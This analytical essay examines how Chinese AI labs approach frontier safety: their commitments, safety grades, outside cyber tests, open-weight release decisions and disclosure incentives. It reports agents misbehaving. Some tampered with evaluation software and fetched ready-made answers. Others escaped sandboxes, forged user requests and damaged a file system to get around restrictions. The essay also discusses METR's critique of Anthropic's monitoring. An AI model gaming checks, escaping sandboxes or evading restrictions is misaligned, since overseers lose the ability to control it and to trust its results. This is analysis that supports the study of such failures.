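Engineers at Chinese companies rarely write about "loss of control" in the sense that worries philosophers. They do write about reward hacking, a less dramatic problem that can lead to it. In June 2026, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. They concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville compares this with OpenAI's experience. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points along the way. The agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and never finished the race. Ten years later, OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

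Engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco describe the same mechanism, and the Qwen team sounds, if anything, more pessimistic about fixing it. Colville also found that technical papers from Chinese labs describe agents exploiting network access that their test environments had left open, and in some cases crashing internal infrastructure, but none reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment.

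The Qwen researchers and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI agree on the mechanism, but they may disagree about how serious its effects could be. Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind" treats keeping increasingly capable AI aligned as a problem that calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The Qwen paper is about training a coding agent, and a reader could accept all of its claims while expecting nothing worse than broken software.

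In July, Graylin and colleagues reported that loss of control was still largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities, and that misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons got comparatively little attention. ByteDance's team and Yao's remarks came later, after the summer's break-ins. Opinion in the companies may have moved quickly, or Graylin may have met people who were less concerned than their colleagues. Both are probably true to some extent.

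### Self-improvement

Chinese companies have said least about AI systems that help build their successors. The people Graylin met at Chinese labs defined AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. A co-founder of Z.ai seemed to be boasting more than warning when they told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026.

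The statement closest to a warning comes from outside the frontier developers, from Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist at Fangcun AI, a Chinese company that evaluates other companies' models. He said in the Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that if AI takes a larger part in developing the next generation of AI, safety supervision may have to cover the development process as well as the finished product. Western labs say something similar. But Fangcun's business depends on demand for safety evaluations, and Dong does not decide how Tencent or DeepSeek trains its models.

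OpenAI, by contrast, publishes data on how much its coding agents speed up its own research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has gone further, calling for companies to pace development across the whole frontier, though he thinks American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. Qian quotes his conclusion that democracies should keep that lead "as large as possible".

Several developers at Chinese labs gave Graylin a different argument. They said that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips, because a lab short of computing power will cut corners on testing. This argument is self-serving, much as Amodei's is convenient for Anthropic, but it may be true. The two sides could agree about the danger of self-improving AI and still disagree about whether giving Chinese labs more chips would increase or reduce it.

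### The scientists who do not work for the companies

The Chinese figures foreigners hear about most often in discussions of AI risk work outside these companies. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, is a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with a former vice minister of foreign affairs and an adviser to the State Council, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). (Andrew Yao is not Tencent's Yao Shunyu.) Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both of which are state-backed. Zhang Bo heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

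They have talked about these risks for longer than most company scientists. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces Huang's interest to a 2015 article on machines that could surpass the human brain. In 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Zhou argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, a principle he calls the "45-degree law". In 2022 Zhang said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary, meaning that neural networks behave in ways their makers cannot predict.

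Logogram thinks the experts largely mean what they say about AI safety, because they made most of their remarks in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted the remarks abroad. It also suspects that some experts comment on AI safety partly to look farsighted.

Even if sincere, their views are poor evidence of what company staff think. Huang has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but his own academy, unlike Zhou's laboratory, has not been a major producer of safety research. If a chairman's opinions are an unreliable guide to his own institute's work, they reveal little about what an engineer at DeepSeek believes. Similarly, the views of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who campaigns on AI risk, would be poor evidence of what Meta's engineers think.

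The scientists' incentives differ too. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger, while a product manager at Alibaba has one to play it down. Graylin noticed the same split in Shanghai, where loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions but not in the companies' labs.

Chinese AI companies have some ties to the academic institutions. Moonshot and Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua's network, and the Beijing academy is known for training people who later work elsewhere in the field. Many company researchers must have heard the arguments about frontier risk, perhaps from their own teachers, but they may not have been persuaded.

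### What the paper counts can show

Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the six months before its publication in May 2024, and identified 11 key research groups that had written a substantial share of them. By mid-2026, Concordia's database included 50 to 60 papers a month, roughly four times as many.

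The growth rate depends on the starting point. The same database shows a couple of papers a month in 2023 but nearly 15 a month over a period that began late that year, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Output may have jumped that winter, or Concordia may have changed its criteria for counting papers. Either way, output has clearly grown. Labenz estimates that the US and the rest of the English-speaking world produce anywhere from 50 to a few hundred papers a month, so the Chinese total is no longer tiny by comparison.

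These totals combine papers from universities, state-backed laboratories and companies, so a quadrupling of the total does not show how much work inside the companies has grown, if at all. Labenz's impression is that universities do most of the work, because China lacks the independent non-profit groups that built the field in the West. Zhou Bowen, for instance, supervised one of the papers that Labenz picks out as closest to Western research.

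Publications could also understate what companies do, because company researchers may have good reasons to keep a test private, whereas university researchers need papers to get a job. The research firm SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm acknowledged that the companies might have run tests without publishing them.

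### Visitors' accounts

The best evidence of what ordinary staff think comes from people who have visited the labs or worked in them. Labenz spoke to researchers and company leaders after agreeing not to name them or their employers. He learned that one large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and writes a report on them. The report could be for a concerned safety team, or for a strategy department watching for the next American regulation.

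Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes technicians eager to exchange technical knowledge with foreign experts, but cautions that everyone the group met was trying to make a good impression. The Beijing News, which covered the same trip, quoted a blunter anonymous source, who said that "our experience in technical practice is ahead of these visiting scholars" but made an exception for top American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The remark suggests that a Chinese engineer may find a conversation with an Anthropic researcher more worthwhile than one with a visiting scholar.

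Former employees can speak more freely. Zhang Chi, a researcher at ByteDance Seed from 2025 to 2026 who now teaches at Peking University, gave an interview under his own name for Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. He talked about the company's two-hour naps and the shortcuts Chinese labs take to catch up, but the interview was not about safety.

These accounts can show that some people at Chinese companies follow the Western debate closely, but they cannot show what proportion of staff would rank loss of control above data leaks, or whether Yao Shunyu is typical of Tencent. The visitors did not choose people at random or ask them all the same questions, and staff who agree to meet foreigners are probably more interested in foreign concerns than their colleagues are. An anonymous questionnaire in Chinese and English, given to company researchers at a large machine learning conference,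 would be a better way to find out than more lab visits.

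## What Chinese companies do about frontier risk

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the voluntary Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the commitments.

### The Chinese commitments and the Seoul commitments

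Seven months earlier, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign, although the organisers had approached others. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) shows that the wording of the two texts is identical in places. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) quotes several of the Chinese clauses in English.

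| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attack the company's own models ("red teaming") to find severe threats | Assess safety before release, then keep testing throughout the model's life, including red teaming and alignment checks |
| Red lines | Set limits for severe risks and plan what to do if a model reaches them | No equivalent |
| Transparency | Tell governments and the public about capabilities, limitations and risks | Much the same |
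| Organisation | Build internal structures to keep frontier models safe | Much the same |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More comprehensive security requirements |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | Take appropriate safety measures |
| Research and public benefit | Study the risks of large models and apply models to global problems | Much the same |

The biggest difference between the Seoul and Chinese promises is that the Chinese ones don't include red lines. Under the Seoul promises, a company must decide before testing a model which results would be too dangerous and what it would do about them. The Chinese promises also require testing, but a company could keep them and still release a model that it found gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to signal support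 for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The Chinese text has an open-source clause, which is important to companies that publish their weights, but it lets each company decide what is "appropriate".

A voluntary promise may also matter more in China than in California. AIIA working groups drafted an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to it. Signatories therefore have some reason to expect the 2024 promises to become law.

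### What the signatories have done since

The China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with a new clause on preventing the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five more companies signed. DeepSeek was missing from the signatories, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which gives no reason. In February 2026, 13 companies signed another set of commitments, on the safety of AI agents, which AI Safety in China mentions as part of AIIA's work.

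Companies have signed safety commitments more readily than they have carried them out. In 2025 AI Frontiers judged that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and called compliance elsewhere patchy. The clearest case is Z.ai, which promised in Seoul to set out red lines but had still not published a frontier safety framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

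Having a framework isn't worth much in itself. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found substantial differences. The frameworks from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere focus more on the risks of particular uses than on catastrophes. Some Western companies also publish because a California law has required large frontier developers, since January 2026, to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Chinese law has no such requirement, which explains part of the difference between Anthropic and Alibaba.

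Chinese companies could copy a domestic framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It supplies what the commitments left out by setting "yellow lines" and "red lines". As a model nears a yellow line, the framework calls for stronger protection and more oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it lowers the barriers to acquiring harmful agents. The laboratory offers the framework as an example, and no company has to use it.

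Some companies may be doing more than they publish. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without releasing the results. If so, DeepSeek has kept its promise to test, but the commitments also promise transparency about risks, which unpublished tests don't provide.

### How many publish their results

Two groups have counted published safety results, one by developer and the other by release. Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading developers had published results with at least one release over a year. SemiAnalysis found results for only 31 of 857 releases (3.6%) from nine developers. Nine of those 31 releases had results out by launch day, according to The Indian Express.

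Both counts can be right, because Concordia counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted models. A developer needed only one published result in a year to be among Concordia's five. SemiAnalysis went back to 2021 and used a much stricter standard. According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, a qualifying result had to be a number or a substantive finding about a named model, and a result for a flagship didn't count for its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship and then released seven smaller versions would score one out of eight. The 857 releases also included 116 research models, which few people would expect to come with a safety report. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies, since they name and count their versions differently.

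So the 3.6% figure overstates the problem, and "half of the leading developers" understates it. SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A large number of minor releases cannot explain that finding. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, which also release many minor models. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

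### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, under 37 headings. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas by what they thought a company should be doing, rather than by comparing the companies with each other. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The overall score averages their assessments on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

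| Company | Country | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
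| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three leading American developers are well ahead, but the ranking below them does not follow nationality. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral, and they also beat Meta on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks and user privacy. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. The reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with some protection against threats from models it uses internally.

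The reviewers also thought that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation, with little due to the companies' own leadership. They described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". This is harsh but fair as a judgement of the strategy, though a manager at Alibaba could reply that Chinese companies are supposed to follow the government.

Part of the index measures participation in Western initiatives. Its ten information-sharing indicators include reporting under a G7 scheme, signing the EU's code of practice, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. None is named after the Chinese commitments. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Different indicators would probably have raised the Chinese companies' scores a little, but not on risk assessment, where the indicators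 measure whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check.

Z.ai's grade has fallen from a D to a D-, and DeepSeek's from a D to an F, since the Future of Life Institute's previous edition. That edition had praised Z.ai for sharing more about how it assessed risks. The grades of xAI and OpenAI also fell. But the evidence stops in early June, before Z.ai and Moonshot made the decisions described below and before ByteDance set up its safety team. The institute did not grade ByteDance, Tencent or Moonshot.

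### What outside testers found

Besides reading how a company describes its work in published documents, outsiders can test how its models behave. They can run some of these tests without the company's permission, especially when the weights are public.

Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests Chinese and foreign models in the areas of cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It gives each model a risk index for each area, which rises with the model's capabilities and falls as its safeguards improve. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which introduced the platform, the highest index recorded rose over a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax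 models rose early and then fell in some areas, so Chinese developers seem able to improve their safeguards when they work on them.

Later editions are more worrying. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, though the new version may account for part of the increase. These results reflect poorly on the companies that Concordia works with.

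In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, jointly ran a narrower but more demanding test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attack software or carry out offensive operations. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 real browser vulnerabilities, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while the best models reached it on about 20 of the 41.

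K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so success there doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-defended bank.

The test shows that K3's safeguards failed, but it doesn't show whether American models' safeguards would have held up better, because the testers had switched those off to measure the models' full abilities. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that a separate British study that month also found DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals easy to overcome. That study put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the closed models on narrow cyber tasks, but about seven months behind on attacking whole networks.

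Chinese state testers have been slower to look at these risks. In 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it added "frontier safety" to its AI Safety Benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its first results under the new benchmark covered agents on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. According to AI Safety in China, the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. CAICT also tends to anonymize results, which shields developers from public pressure that might make them act.

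### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3's weights

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and announced that it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights. The company said the model had become too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release them immediately, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the update's main aims and attributes the gains to additional training of the same base model used for GLM-5.2. Z.ai also claimed that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

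*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the two weeks to evaluate the model with security partners it had vetted, and then released the weights. GrizzlyBear5678, an early user of the weights, complained in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that the model was now too cautious to get any work done. One complaint proves very little, though if Z.ai had spent two weeks strengthening the controls, we would expect some users to notice.

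The delay may have set Z.ai back only a few days. The model itself launched on schedule, so customers could presumably pay for it while the weights stayed private. A two-week wait for the weights is also close to normal. Moonshot, a competitor, launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and uploaded the weights 11 days later, on July 27.

The delay's fixed length is the bigger weakness. Z.ai announced the release date before it had finished testing, and nobody outside the company knows what result would have made it wait longer. A red line of the kind Z.ai promised in Seoul would have specified that result in advance. Still, Z.ai did more than most open-weight developers have done by telling the public that its model was dangerous enough to delay, naming the danger and bringing in outsiders to test for it.

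### Moonshot makes its model worse at hacking

In October, Moonshot removed material about hacking from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and kept the general coding material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Its engineers had found that the hacking material had unintentionally got into the text used midway through training and the practice tasks from which the model later learns by trial and error.

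Moonshot then compared the restricted model with a similar one trained without the changes. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted model scored 90.5% and the restricted one 81.0%, The Indian Express reported, so the restricted model failed twice as often. It still beat the previous Kimi model, which means Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but did not reverse it.

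Moonshot probably gave up more with this decision than Z.ai did with its own. A weaker score is permanent, and it deters security companies that would use such a model to check their own software. Moonshot also had to train a comparison model when computing power was scarce. But Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, and a government tester might find a larger or smaller one.

Neither decision changes the pace of development. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month this autumn, while Dario Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models rejected slowing down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

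### What open weights do to a safeguard

Moonshot worked on the training data because most other safeguards would have stopped working once it released the weights. A company that runs its model as an online service can check who its customers are, filter their requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. If someone gets round the filter, the company can quickly fix it. These safeguards run on the company's computers, so they do not apply once people download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests or lacking certain knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing open-weight models, points out that users can retrain the model to get round even those.

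A gap in a model's knowledge should last longer than a trained refusal because there is less for anyone to unlock, though someone with the right data could presumably restore some of what is missing. Researchers are also working on ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model or make its safeguards resist tampering. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that critics find these methods either damage useful abilities or fail under pressure, but it argues that it is far too early to give up on them.

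The developer also cannot take a model back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that the result is "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Testing before release therefore matters more for Z.ai than for Anthropic, which can tighten its filters after release. Yet Z.ai took two weeks to release its model, whereas Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards.

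Open models also spread abilities that closed ones had kept behind safeguards. The institute warned that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). With a lag of four to seven months, a bank has roughly that long to fix the security flaws a Mythos-class model can find.

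*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a counterargument from a senior engineer at Z.ai. The engineer argued that the best Chinese models are now so large that few actors have enough computing power to run them at a scale that could threaten China's national security, and that the only country that does, the United States, already has better models. This may reassure Beijing, but it is less reassuring for potential victims of crime, such as a hospital in Manila. A criminal could attack a hospital without running a model at that scale, and could rent access from a company that hosts it.

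Closed models can be misused too. NDTV Profit cites a Forbes report that a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude to attack as many as 100 organisations. Anthropic could in principle close the hacker's account, but DeepSeek and Moonshot could do nothing about a downloaded copy of their models.

### Tiered rules

Keeping the weights private would be safest, but it could lose a Chinese company most of its foreign customers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has explained that Americans won't accept a Chinese company's online service, so the company has to release its models openly to enter the market. This is one reason Chinese lawyers have become interested in "tiered governance" (分级管理), under which the rules for releasing a model would depend on how dangerous or important it is.

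Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-tier scheme at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology at the core of national security would normally stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

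Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University sort models by both capability and how widely they are likely to spread. In their scheme, which AI Safety in China summarises, a powerful model with restricted distribution can rank below an equally powerful one that anyone can download. This fits the problem better than Chen's tiers, because Chen's top tier would not distinguish models kept closed because they are too dangerous for the public from those kept closed because they are too valuable to share with foreigners.

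Officials have not adopted any of this. They allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* concludes from this that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. A tiered system would also need someone to test each model before release and assign it a tier. Liao and Zhang propose a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI to do this, with experts from industry and government. Without one, the company releasing a model would probably choose the tier itself.

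### Anthropic by the same yardstick

Western laboratories do better than Chinese ones on most of these measures, but they have been backing away from pledges to pause unilaterally if a model nears a red line, a promise the Chinese commitments left out. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its firm commitments with revisable plans and regular risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

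Those reports do give outsiders something to check. Anthropic's August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR reviewed the part on misaligned models and published its findings on October 20. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because its safeguards or alignment training worked. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

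METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic is the most transparent of the nine companies, so the comparison with Chinese companies needs care. A well-written safety report from Alibaba or Z.ai would not be strong evidence of good safety practices either.

It was not the first such disagreement. The February edition argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for that review too. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic later gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal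 data and interviews with staff for a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but then made redactions that limited what METR could publish.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints Amodei's defence of Anthropic, in which he lists safety decisions that cost the company money. They include the delay to Mythos and filters against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors mention them in sales pitches. These sacrifices are larger than Z.ai's two weeks or Moonshot's 9.5 points, but Anthropic also has far more money.

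No Chinese developer is known to have let an outside group examine its internal evidence and publish a critical verdict. Z.ai came closest by having vetted partners test a model, but they did not assess the company itself. METR's main reason for thinking that Anthropic's risk was low would apply even more to Chinese models, since they are six to nine months behind, but it will apply less with every release. When it stops applying to Claude, Anthropic can still restrict access to a model after launch. Moonshot and Z.ai would have to notice that it no longer applied to their own models before they uploaded the weights.

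## How far company safety work can be relied on

METR could publish a critical verdict on Anthropic because Anthropic had let it see internal evidence. A Western researcher who talks to someone at DeepSeek or Moonshot will usually have only that person's word and whatever the company has published. A sceptic would give both very little weight, for these reasons:

1. Researchers at Chinese companies depend on an employer and a party-state that can punish unwelcome findings.
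2. Statements about safety cost little to make.
3. People outside the company cannot check them.
4. So the statements tell a foreign counterpart little, and may serve other ends.

A company's statement about safety is evidence of care only if a careful company is more likely to make it than a careless one. Suppose that every careful company would sign a certain pledge, and that nine in ten careless ones would too. Someone who initially put the chance that a company was careful at 50% should raise it to only about 53% after the company signed.

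Fear of punishment adds a bias, because companies tend to withhold bad news more than good news. But this makes the bad news they do release more believable, since a company with reasons to hide its failures seldom invents them.

### Who can punish a researcher

The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblower policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company forbids retaliation. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Alibaba got 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai got 0.

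The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a zero may mean only that it found nothing. Google's score rests largely on a survey that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer. Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing. DeepSeek may have a policy that only its staff can read, but a foreign researcher can't count on it.

How a company treats employees who speak up matters more than its policy. In August 2021 an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexually assaulting her, and said the company had ignored her earlier complaints. Alibaba fired the manager. In November it also fired her, for "spreading false information", along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case inside the company. The case did not involve AI, but Alibaba engineers may well remember it when deciding whether to report an alarming test result.

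Western companies have such cases too. Meta's policy scored about nine times as high as Alibaba's, yet Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir and exposes her to a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, which could mean that none occurred or that it went unreported.

How far company safety work can be relied on depends more on the state than on the employer. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) points out that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work. He argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party.

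Z.ai's experience suggests how this can limit disclosure. The company built a public ledger of security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said it listed only flaws that were already public. It later removed the ledger, and now says on its website that future findings will be published through state databases. Colville concludes that even a company willing to disclose depends on what the government allows.

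The party does tolerate some alarming findings, though. On September 30 Zeng Yi, who runs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute, warned in a Central Party School newspaper that AI could cause a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. He added that covering up problems would make such a disaster only a matter of time. A company researcher probably risks little by writing that AI agents tend to cheat, but would risk much more by disclosing a specific incident, such as their employer's agent hacking a hospital.

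### What Chinese engineers admit about their agents

Chinese engineers have reported many problems with their own models, as Colville's October survey of the technical papers Chinese labs published in 2026 shows. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported that agents looked for answers outside their sandboxes, using whatever network access the sandboxes allowed.

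DeepSeek has been the most forthcoming. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek's agents practise and take tests. One unit of the system serves about three million sandboxes a day. The paper, co-authored by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls agent execution "untrustworthy" because agents searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from users. After the engineers restricted access, one agent tried to get round the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

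Other failures were accidents. One agent crashed a machine's operating system by searching files too broadly, and another attacked its own environment instead of the target during a hacking exercise. The engineers have since tightened access to files and networks, but they write that these controls address only part of the problem.

This paper is more believable than many safety reports. It is about infrastructure, and the engineers bring up misbehaviour because it spoils training results and takes down servers that other jobs are using. But it gives examples without frequencies, so readers can't tell whether one agent in a hundred behaves like this or one in a million.

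Alibaba's Qwen team did give frequencies in *The Verification Horizon*, its June 2026 paper on rewarding coding agents. The team ran an automated review of one model's attempts at programming tasks and found that the model tampered with the evaluation software in 8.25% of them. Those attempts passed less often than average. The model fetched a ready-made solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall.

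The team then filtered out badly designed tasks and monitored how the agent reached its answers. Across three versions of a well-known coding benchmark, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The apparent score, which combines the two, fell from about 69% to 61%. A company that cared only about its ranking would be unlikely to publicize that drop. But the team had a self-interested reason to fix the problem, since a model that learns to cheat does not learn to program. The 0.56% includes only the cheating that the team's own monitor caught.

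In another paper in September, Alibaba researchers compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers. That result favors Alibaba, although Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure whether any attempt succeeded.

The premise that companies give up little by making safety statements is therefore true of pledges but much less true of detailed admissions. An engineer at OpenAI could learn something from the DeepSeek and Qwen papers regardless of why the companies published them.

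### What they leave out

Omissions are harder to judge. Colville found that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was candid about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but did not say whether its agents try to escape. Moonshot described its trouble controlling K3 without mentioning that the model tends to leave its sandbox to look for answers. The American startup Frontier Security discovered this in August, when it tested K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that let the model reach certain websites. K3 immediately went to GitHub, where programmers share code.

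Companies also withhold entire tests, as DeepSeek reportedly did with its tests for self-replication. Foreign researchers have no good reason to assume that an unpublished result is either reassuring or alarming.

None of the papers in Colville's survey reports that an agent caused a security incident on someone else's systems, and no outside evaluator has produced evidence of one. This is limited reassurance, because Chinese companies are required to report serious incidents to the authorities but are not required to disclose them publicly.

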